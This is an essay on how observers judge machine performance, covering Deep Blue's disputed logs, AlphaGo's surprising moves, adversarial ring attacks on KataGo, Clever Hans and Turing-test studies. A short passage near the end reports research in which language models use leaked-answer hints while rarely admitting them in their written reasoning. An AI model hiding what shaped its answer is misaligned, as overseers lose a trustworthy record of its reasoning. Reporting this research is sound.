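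How hard a problem is for an engine depends on how far ahead it has to look. Deep Blue's search revealed the trouble with 37.Qb6 in its eleventh round, within three minutes, but the perpetual check lay a few ply beyond its reach. Chabris adds that some moves in the drawing line were "quiet", meaning they forced nothing. Deep Blue extended its search mainly along forcing moves, so it would have given up on such a line sooner than on a string of checks. Kasparov ranked the two problems by how hard they were for a person, a habit that Dreyfuss and Raux later measured in experiments. As Schaeffer and Plaat remarked, Kasparov had missed the draw himself, so perhaps it wasn't so easy.

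The position may not have been a draw. In *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, Dann Corbit and other computer-chess enthusiasts were still arguing about it more than a decade later. Hyatt recalled that several people had spent a whole night running every computer they had to convince everyone it was a draw, and that at least two programs found one after nearly 24 hours. Uri Blass thought those programs were wrong and that White kept an advantage after the queen move. If he is right, Deep Blue's supposed blunder was hardly a mistake, and Kasparov had much less to explain.

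The theory of a hidden grandmaster was also weak because a person who helped on only some moves could account for any mixture of good and bad play. The theory would also have fit the game if Deep Blue had found the draw, so Kasparov could not support it by pointing to the inconsistency and needed evidence other than the moves.

### Who got the logs, and when

After the fifth game, on May 10, Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal Deep Blue's logs so that he could study them after the match. Chandrasekaran (1997) reports in the Washington Post article *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* that IBM agreed that day to place a copy with a neutral party. The next evening, after Deep Blue had won the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the team, said that parts of them might eventually appear in scientific journals and that the computer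 had received no human help during the games. Kasparov did not directly accuse anyone of cheating, but he said there was probably no way to prove that Deep Blue had made any particular move.

Later accounts of what happened to the logs seem to conflict, partly because they are about different logs and different people. Chabris wrote ten days after the match that Kasparov's side had received the log for game 2, and that Kasparov's spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. The match's appeals committee found no cheating. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had trained Deep Blue, wrote in the comments under Albert Silver's article that IBM gave him copies in 1997. Mader says IBM made the logs public on its website roughly three years after it dismantled the machine.

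During the match IBM had a respectable reason for keeping the logs private, since Kasparov could have used them to see how Deep Blue evaluated positions he might play again. That reason was much weaker after the match. Benjamin wrote that IBM saw no urgency because "nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists", and he asked why the company should have to prove a negative. But the world champion had questioned the result in front of the world's press, and IBM could have answered him with little effort.

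IBM also refused a rematch. In October, Keene's *Blue funk* (1997) reported that the company had retired Deep Blue from chess and assigned it to analyzing data on finance, investment and medicine. A spokesperson said that IBM had climbed Mount Everest and it was time to move on. Kasparov compared the company to an investor who takes his profits and runs. Campbell said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the team had achieved its goal and wanted to work on other problems, but that before the last game he had expected a drawn match and probably a rematch.

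None of this is strong evidence of cheating. IBM had just received publicity worth an estimated $200 million for a prize fund of $1.1 million and could only lose by playing again, so it had reason to avoid a rematch whether or not it had cheated. The secrecy did more harm by leaving people without evidence that could have changed their minds. Everyone had to rely on their general opinion of IBM's honesty, which was low among Kasparov's supporters.

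### What logs prove

Benjamin argued that the logs show each of Deep Blue's moves as the first move in its main line just before the machine played it. If the logs are genuine, this is good evidence against human interference, because an operator who overruled the program would normally leave a mismatch between the move in the log and the move on the board. A mismatch alone would not prove interference, though, because the bug in game 1 made the machine play a different move from the one its search had chosen, and a log of that could look just like a human override.

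Logs also leave out nearly everything that happens in a search. Tan told Horgan that even recording 20 billion positions was hard, so the machine printed only its principal line, the sequence it rated best for both sides. This may be why Kasparov's spokesman found the game 2 log inadequate. Someone asking why a machine avoided a tempting capture would want to see the line that refutes it, but the log for move 37 shows only a lower score and a new top-rated move.

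The most serious objection is that IBM could have altered the logs. A reader replying to Benjamin pointed out that the company had plenty of time to add material before printing them, and that its share price gave it a motive. Benjamin's observation about the main line doesn't rule this out, since a forger would make sure to get that part right. The copy Kasparov's side received in May 1997 would be a better safeguard, because anyone could check it against the version IBM later put online.

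The easiest way for IBM to make a convincing forgery would have been to let Deep Blue search the position and save the output. If that search produced 37.Be4, the machine could find the move and there was no need for a forgery. IBM would have needed to invent scores only if Deep Blue kept choosing another move, and those scores would have had to rise and fall in a way that looked right to other programmers.

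A forum post, *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, suggests that IBM should have shown well-designed logs live on a web page, or at least on monitors in the building. That would have ruled out later editing, but it would also have let Kasparov's side follow the machine's analysis during a game. Handing a sealed copy to the arbiter after each game might have been fairer. Neither measure would have ruled out that someone with access to the computer had influenced the search itself. An independent observer would have had to watch the machine and its operators to rule that out.

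### What reruns add

In a rerun, an investigator gives an engine the same position and sees which move it chooses. On the night of game 2, Kasparov's assistants ran several positions on their own computers. This could show what their engines would play, but Deep Blue had special hardware and evaluated positions differently, so it might have chosen other moves.

The best test would have been to rerun Deep Blue itself with its settings from game 2, though even that might not have reproduced the game. Deep Blue divided its search among hundreds of chips, and small differences in timing could change which chip did what and when. Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently if the team restarted it from the same position. A single failure to play 37.Be4 would therefore have proved little. A hundred runs would have shown how often the machine chose the move,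 and under Bayes' rule a suspicion like Kasparov's depends on that frequency. Nobody could measure it after IBM dismantled the machine.

Other engines are an imperfect substitute, but people have tried many of them.

| Engine | Position | Choice | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 8.0 (1996) | Before move 37 | Be4 | Corbit's thread |
| Fritz 5.32 | Before move 37 | Did not find Be4 | Corbit's thread |
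| Crafty | Before move 37 | Qb6, then Be4 | Hyatt |
| Fritz 9, after 21 hours | Before move 36 | Qb6 | Mader |
| Deep Shredder 9, after 47 hours | Before move 36 | Qb6 | Mader |
| Houdini 4, Stockfish 6, Komodo 8 | Before move 36 | axb5 | Albert Silver |
| Stockfish 14.1 | Before move 37 | Be4 | Corbit's thread |

Crafty's run is the most informative about the log. It ranked Qb6 first through 22 rounds, scoring it at about 1.1 pawns. In the next round, six seconds into the search, Qb6 failed low. Its score eventually fell to about half a pawn, and Crafty switched to Be4. Crafty's scores and depths aren't directly comparable with Deep Blue's, but an independent program went through the same sequence that IBM's log records. This makes it harder to believe that someone invented the log to cover up a grandmaster's move.

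Kasparov wrote in Time that even weeks after the match no other chess program had been able to evaluate the consequences of Deep Blue's position correctly. But Rebel 8.0, which came out in 1996, chose 37.Be4 when a contributor to Corbit's thread ran it in 2021 for an hour on a modern computer imitating an old one. This shows that an ordinary commercial program of the time had enough chess knowledge to find the move. It doesn't show that Rebel could have played it in a real game, because the contributor had not worked out how long the search would have taken on a machine from 1996. He also suggested that Kasparov had formed his idea of computer chess from Fritz, whose maker Kasparov worked with. Fritz was notorious for grabbing pawns, and the version in the table, 5.32, did not find the move.

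The results for move 36 took longer to become clear. In 2006 Mader estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions before playing 36.axb5. He let Fritz 9 examine 74 billion and Deep Shredder 9 65 billion, and both still chose 36.Qb6. He found this odd because he expected newer programs to make better use of the same amount of searching. But the score for Qb6 had fallen as both programs searched deeper, from a high of 2 pawns to about 1 in Fritz and from 1.39 to 0.52 in Deep Shredder.

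By 2015 three leading engines chose 36.axb5. Komodo 8 took two and a quarter minutes and searched 686 million positions, about an eightieth of the number Mader estimated for Deep Blue. Albert Silver also found that 36.Qb6 was not a mistake if White followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. Since Deep Blue had more than one good move, good engines could easily disagree, and their disagreement in 2006 was weak evidence of human help.

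When a later engine picks the same moves as Deep Blue, that is evidence against Kasparov's premise that no machine could have played like this. Without that premise, the moves fit a computer at least as well as a person and give no reason to suspect human help. The match between engines doesn't show that Deep Blue was unaided in 1997, because a hidden grandmaster would also have found good moves. The log adds evidence about what happened on the day, and its main weakness is that IBM controlled it.

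### Kasparov's answer

In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), which Corbit's thread quotes, Kasparov wrote that he had been wrong about what mattered most and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He said the moves that had crushed his morale in game 2 "were unique only for the time", and that within five years commercial engines on standard servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. Mader's reruns suggest that this is slightly overstated, because two leading engines still rejected 36.axb5 nine years after the match. But Kasparov had also checked 37.Be4 himself, and the engine on his laptop slightly favored it in less than ten seconds.

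Jonathan Schaeffer, who had defended Deep Blue in 1997, reviewed the book in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017) and was surprised by how often Kasparov apologized. Kasparov was still angry that IBM had refused him a rematch, and he called science the real victim. He wrote that people had asked him countless times whether Deep Blue cheated and that he had always said he didn't know, but after twenty years his answer was "no".

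## AlphaGo's moves and the commentators who took them for mistakes

Kasparov suspected Deep Blue because one of its moves looked too human. In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that looked too bad for any strong player, and the expert commentator first thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place.

AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. The program ran on servers in the United States, while Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee and placed its stones. Huang could therefore have put a stone in the wrong place by mistake.

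### Why a stone on the fifth line looked wrong

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Territory is easiest to secure near the edge, because the edge acts as a wall. Players count lines inward from the edge, so a row of stones on the third line encloses two points per stone, and a row on the fourth encloses three. Stones farther in mostly give a player influence over the center.

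In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the center, to press it towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth. The defender gets territory along the side and the attacker gets influence. If the target is on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth. Players thought this gave away too much, because the defender can then build a row worth three points per stone instead of two.

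In game 2, Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit at P10, on the fifth line. The computer scientist Ken Regan, who was watching, wrote in his blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that he first took the move for a beginner's, because White could firm up the whole right side by answering at Q10.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

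A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't search every line to a useful depth as Deep Blue did. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search.

The policy network gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the human's move, and it got 57% right on positions it had not seen. Each probability therefore estimates how likely a strong human is to play that move, and the most likely move isn't always the best.

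The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They used games played by this improved copy to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. They kept the version that imitated humans for suggesting moves during the search. It worked better there, presumably because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

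To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it followed the move a, in position s, with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant that the team set to 5. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

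The second term in the formula favors moves that humans like, but it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often. Suppose there are only two moves. The policy network gives an ordinary move a probability of 99.99% and a shoulder hit 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Simulations of the ordinary move average 0.10, equivalent to a 55% chance of winning. Simulations of the shoulder hit would average 0.20, or 60%, but the search hasn't run any yet, and an untried move starts with a Q of zero.

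| Simulations so far | Tries: ordinary move | Tries: shoulder hit | Score: ordinary move | Score: shoulder hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.258 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 58,300 | 58,300 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 130,000 | 58,300 | 71,700 | 0.131 | 0.200 |

For the first 58,000 simulations, the search tries only the ordinary move. Then the two moves' scores become equal, the search tries the shoulder hit once, and the result raises the shoulder hit's score to 0.26. From then on the search chooses the shoulder hit, which eventually has been tried more often than the ordinary move, so AlphaGo plays it.

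Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, inferred from the published method that move 37's value in the search must have been high enough to outweigh the low probability of a human playing it. Bailey attributed that high value to the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the fast playouts also imitated humans. Bailey also found nothing in the AlphaGo paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move. In the invented example, a search that stopped at 50,000 simulations would have played the ordinary move without trying the better one.

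### From misclick to masterpiece

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, was commentating in English. According to the forum post *What was so great about move 37*, he placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that the person entering the moves had misclicked. Commentators then said that they didn't understand the move, and later that it was known to be bad. Redmond suggested that P7, supporting Black's stones in the lower right, would have been more normal. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply.

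Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, was quicker to admire the move, calling it beautiful and saying it wasn't a human move. Most of the others had changed their minds by the end of the game. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reports that several moves commentators had suspected were errors later turned out to help AlphaGo, and quotes Redmond praising its "dangerous looking moves" because it had made them work. Lee said he had not felt ahead at any point. He later says "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, explaining that he had thought of the program as merely a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move.

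Fan later wrote commentaries on games AlphaGo played against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* he warns readers that a strange early move by White "is no misprint", so he evidently expected them to react as Redmond had.

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". People often repeat the number without "by a human", and Google DeepMind now says on its own page only that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". The number was not AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, or the chance that AlphaGo would choose the move.

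A move that humans almost never play is evidence against a hidden human. With the 1% prior used earlier, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and a 3 in 10 chance that the machine would, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of secret help to about 1 in 300,000. The blog post *Some questions after move 37* (2016) argued, without the arithmetic, that an accusation like Kasparov's would have been absurd here. But the calculation assumes that a secret helper would play like the people in the training data, and a champion might not. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for move 78 in game 4, which Lee played.

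It is less clear how much the move helped. Regan wrote that P10 did not win the game, and cited an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. The professional An Younggil admired Lee's reply as well as the move. But Lee never got the wall that Regan had expected at Q10. He felt he had to defend above the black stone instead, and late in the game AlphaGo forced him back to the second line. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is reported in American Go E-Journal as saying that AlphaGo's estimate favored it from the middle of the game, when professionals couldn't tell who was leading. Google DeepMind calls the move "pivotal", but AlphaGo was the stronger player and might also have won with P7.

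### Errors that passed for strategy

In game 4, three days later, AlphaGo seemed to be winning until Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the center with move 78. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, and many of its moves from 87 to 101 were very poor. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016) describes commentators wondering whether its baffling moves were mistakes or strategies that would eventually work, as other baffling moves had that week. Kasparov's team may have wondered the same about Deep Blue's faulty rook move.

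This time AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were real. During the game Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87". At move 79 the program had put its chance of winning at about 70%, and this estimate was as misleading as the commentary until it collapsed at move 87.

David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru suggested that the search had neglected the important line because it looked unlikely. In the invented example, the search runs 58,000 simulations before first trying a 1 in 10,000 move, so AlphaGo could well have overlooked move 78 before Lee played it. His suggestion explains AlphaGo's reply at move 79 less well, because move 78 was already on the board and the search would have had to neglect one of the later moves too.

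A program of this kind can also play strangely because it is losing. If every sensible move loses against good replies, the search may favor a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks the correct reply. A human sees that reply immediately and finds the threat pointless.

Opinion about move 78 changed in the opposite direction from opinion about move 37. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that Redmond called it "really brilliant" on the day. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that by the next day he had reviewed the game and was convinced that the move didn't work. It had won because AlphaGo answered it wrongly, and DeepMind's team was still trying to find out why.

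Google's summary of game 5 mentions an early move by AlphaGo that "looked like a mistake" but could have been creative and effective. Redmond compared move 48 to the mistake in game 4, and Hassabis said the program had made a bad mistake early on. AlphaGo still won game 5, so a spectator who judged the move by the result would have called it a success.

### Giving up points to win

Professionals also noticed that AlphaGo played slackly near the end of games it was winning, giving up points that any of them would have taken. It did this because its training gave the same reward, +1, for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty.

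Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 90% of the time and a 5-point loss 10% of the time. Another leads to a 1-point win 98% of the time and a 5-point loss 2% of the time. A player who wants the largest average margin takes the first, which averages 17.5 points to the second's 0.88. AlphaGo's training favors the second because it wins more often. After game 2, An Younggil suggested reading a safe move of this kind as a declaration of victory instead of a mistake.

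AlphaGo's goal is unusually easy to establish because its designers published the reward, which depended only on whether it won, not on the margin. Commentators who assumed it was playing for points, as human players generally do, thought its moves were careless.

But the same explanation can excuse a real error, because a program that rates its position as winning will give up points even if that rating is wrong. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond discusses a game between two later versions of the program. He felt that one of them, Master, rated its position as winning and was "closing up shop", as it had against humans. He then wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence.

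### The anonymous Master

In the last days of 2016, an anonymous account called Magister, soon renamed Master, began playing fast games against leading professionals on the Go server Tygem. It later moved to FoxGo. It won 60 games and lost none. Gu Li, who lost to it, offered 100,000 yuan to the first human who could beat it. On January 4, 2017, DeepMind confirmed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo.

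Many players had already guessed that Master was a program. It played about ten games a day with hardly any rest, which was suspicious regardless of its moves. An unbeaten stranger would have been hard to explain in 2015, but by the end of 2016, after the match in Seoul, players knew of a machine that could do this. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, knew in advance that Master was AlphaGo, so his three losses to it are not evidence of whether a champion could have recognized the machine from its play.

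The results are strong evidence of Master's capability. If it had won only 90% of such games on average, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been about 0.2%, and even at 95% it would have been under 5%. But these were fast games against professionals who were trying to play good Go, and other opponents may find weaknesses that good Go never exposes.

### Beating a superhuman engine with a ring

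In 2022 researchers found such a weakness by training a program to beat KataGo, a freely available engine stronger than any human. The program got KataGo to connect its stones in a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo failed to save the ring while it still could, and lost all of it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. The researcher beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, a setting at which top professionals normally can't beat either. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, and won another game after giving that program nine free stones at the start, a handicap that strong players normally give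 to much weaker ones.

Somebody who knew KataGo's record and saw it not respond to the danger might look for a deep sacrifice, as viewers did with AlphaGo in game 4. In one of the human's games against the KGS program, the ring was already doomed at move 189, although it still had several empty points beside it. The capture came almost 50 moves later, and a spectator could have spent all that time waiting for a plan.

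KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not remove the weakness. After further training, an attacking program won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 4,096 simulations per move. The researchers had also found a different attack that led KataGo to give up two stones for no good reason. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks. The researchers then trained another attacker that built a larger, oblong ring, and it beat the network from May 2024. The training seems to have made attacks harder to find and may have narrowed their range. But humans can easily handle the shapes inside all these rings correctly, so KataGo was still failing at something most observers would assume a superhuman player could do.

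### What estimates and results can settle

DeepMind's team, unlike the commentators, could check Redmond's suspicion of a misclick in seconds by comparing the stone on the board with the move AlphaGo had sent. A record of the search would also show whether the program had rated the move far above the alternatives or about equal to them. DeepMind released some of this evidence much sooner than IBM had. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016) announced reviews of all five games that September. Fan Hui prepared them with two 9-dan professionals, and they included the assessments AlphaGo had made as it played.

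Those assessments are good evidence of why AlphaGo played a move but weaker evidence that the move was good. Hassabis said after game 2 that the running estimate was not always correct, and game 4 confirmed this. Regan noted that if AlphaGo and the human experts disagreed about who had been ahead, nobody else could settle the question. Stronger engines have since made such disagreements easier to settle, but their assessments are still estimates.

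Game results are a more independent check, though a single game is very weak evidence about a single move. To test move 37, an investigator could have engines finish the game from the position after P10 and from the position after P7, many times each. If the true chances of winning were 60% and 55%, the investigator would need roughly 1,500 games from each position for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The investigator should also use different engines for the two sides, because a program that plays only itself may never exploit a weakness that both sides share.

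## Controlled experiments, from Clever Hans to Turing tests

Testing a single AlphaGo move could take thousands of games, because good moves differ so little in their effect on the result. In Berlin in 1904, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The effect he was looking for was so large that a few dozen trials revealed it.

Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him much as a school teaches children. Hans answered by tapping with his right forefoot. He appeared to add, spell from a table of letters and know what day of the week a date fell on. Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans* that Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. One of them, a zoologist named Schillings, was skeptical until he got correct answers himself.

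### The commission that looked for tricks

In September 1904, thirteen men met to decide only whether the questioner was helping Hans on purpose. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo, a veterinarian, a physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body, such as his head, his eyes and each hand, while Busch, who knew the tricks of animal training, watched the man as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. Their report ruled out trickery and also "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar".

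Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not said. Stumpf suspected an unintentional signal of an unfamiliar kind, perhaps a faint whisper. He didn't expect a movement, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see one that Busch had missed.

The commission came close to the right test. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, then von Osten came in and asked the horse to do a calculation with it. In five attempts Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. This still surprised the members, because von Osten had not heard the original number. But there is no record that anyone kept the number from the other people in the courtyard, and anyone who knew it could have shown the horse when to stop.

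### What Pfungst varied

Pfungst worked with Stumpf through October and November, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He tested Hans both when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. In the second condition, he tried to make sure that nobody else present knew the answer either, for instance by holding up numbered cards so that only the horse could see them. He alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or sulking could not explain a run of failures.

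To test Hans's addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then gave him each sum again after telling each other their numbers.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
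| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

If the questioner's knowledge had made no difference, a split as lopsided as the one for addition would occur by chance about five times in a trillion.

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he couldn't. His answers also got worse towards evening, as the light faded.

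The smaller blinders that von Osten had first offered show how a weak control can mislead. Hans strained to see past them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted both groups as trials without sight, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time without needing to see anyone.

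Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst, made the same movements. Pfungst then tested this explanation by making them deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

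The signal also explained some behavior that people had presented as proof of the horse's intelligence. If the questioner's head came up slightly late, when Hans was already lowering his hoof for one tap too many, he pulled the hoof back before it touched the ground. He seemed to be correcting his own mistake, but he was reacting to the questioner's late movement.

In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's role. Twenty-five people took turns standing beside him and thinking of a number while he tapped with his hand, and he stopped when he saw their heads move. All but two made the movement, which seldom reached a millimeter, and none of the 25 worked out what he was watching.

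The commission's search for fraud had failed because the people helping Hans didn't know they were doing it. Schillings's honesty reassured observers, but an honest questioner was just as likely to give the signal. Untrained observers also struggled to see the signal even when it had been correctly described to them. After Stumpf published the results, spectators who had learned from Schillings what movements to expect watched von Osten again and reported that they couldn't see any.

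### Hints that language models use and give

Machine-learning researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model scores well by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites research on programs that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some performed just as well when researchers covered up the lungs, which the programs were supposed to be examining. Pfungst had instead blocked the suspected source of help, and the horse's performance collapsed.

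Language models can also pick up answers from the person asking. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested this by adding hints to reasoning problems. On one set of problems, models reached up to 87% accuracy when the hint looked like a leaked answer, but acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning 1–3% of the time. When the hint instead invited them to agree with the user, accuracy reached 77% and they acknowledged it 17–47% of the time. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning as a log would usually have missed the leaked answer.

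Like the people in Pfungst's laboratory, models unintentionally give away what they have in mind. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For four models, guesses based on the story picked the secret from two words 70% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

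### People who failed the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a separate prediction, though people often treat it as the test's pass mark.

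A judge can mistake a program for a person, much as Kasparov did, or a person for a program, as the Turk's believers did. In 1952 Turing suggested that juries should sometimes face a real man, to keep them from answering "It must be a machine" every time without proper thought.

The first contest for the Loebner Prize, which its organizers billed as the first real Turing test, was held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes it from a referee's point of view. Ten members of the public with no special knowledge of computers judged six programs and two people. Equipment trouble had kept out two more human contestants. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes and kept to one announced topic, and the rules banned "trickery or guile". The judges ranked all eight contestants from least to most human and drew a line between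 those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

The judges gave 60 verdicts on programs, and eight of them were "human". Judges classed Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a machine three times out of ten. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Robert Epstein, who organized the contest, gave a slightly different count, reporting that two judges mistook a person for a computer.

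The winning program took "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and half the judges thought it was a person. It worked mostly by repeating the judge's sentences with the pronouns changed, often clumsily. Shieber explains that this was excusable because a whimsical speaker doesn't have to make sense. Judges could forgive the nonsense and credit the program with its lucky replies, just as viewers gave AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt when it blundered.

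The rules may have added a few errors. Judges knew that at least two of the contestants were people, and exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to label a program as human to follow the instructions.

Later judges kept mistaking people for machines. At the 2003 Loebner contest, they gave hidden humans the lowest possible score, "definitely a machine", four times. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* examines transcripts from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park where judges made the same error.

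Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, measured how often people mistake AI for humans and humans for AI. They recruited 500 people online, and each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. They called real people human only 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that people become more likely to mistake humans for AI as they expect more of AI.

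These rates make a single verdict very weak evidence. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a person or GPT-4. By Bayes' rule, if a judge says "human", the chance that the partner is a person is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.54), or 55%. If the judge says "AI", the chance that it is GPT-4 is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.33), or 58%. Yet when judges called GPT-4 human, their average confidence was 73%.

The experiment included ELIZA to show that the judges weren't simply gullible or guessing. If they had failed to recognize even ELIZA, their failure with GPT-4 would have revealed little about GPT-4. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game with many more participants, over 1.5 million, but conversations lasted only two minutes. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a bot.

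### The three-party test and its prompt

Jones and Bergen then ran the test as Turing had described it, with a person and a machine at the same time. A judge chatted with both on a split screen for five minutes and then chose the human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, reports that 284 people took part in the original experiments, each completing eight rounds. Another 205 took part in a replication that allowed 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen released their results in 2025, and in 2026 a scientific journal published a version that included the replication. Dolan (2026) gives the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

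| System | Instructions | Minutes | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 | 17% |

Judges who met GPT-4.5 with its persona decided that it, rather than the real person, was the human in nearly three out of four games, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose LLaMa in 56% of games in the first experiments, which was not significantly different from chance.

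In the basic instructions, the researchers told the model only that it was in a Turing test. In the persona instructions, they told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges mostly made small talk and tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and informal directness as signs of a human. The researchers had therefore told the models to adopt much of the manner that judges associated with humans.

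The prompting was help hidden from the judges, though the researchers reported it fully. Without it, GPT-4.5's success rate fell by half. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to reduce this help. They described their experiment to a model and asked it to write the role prompt. Its prompt called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's reply. They then ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to detect it, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language.

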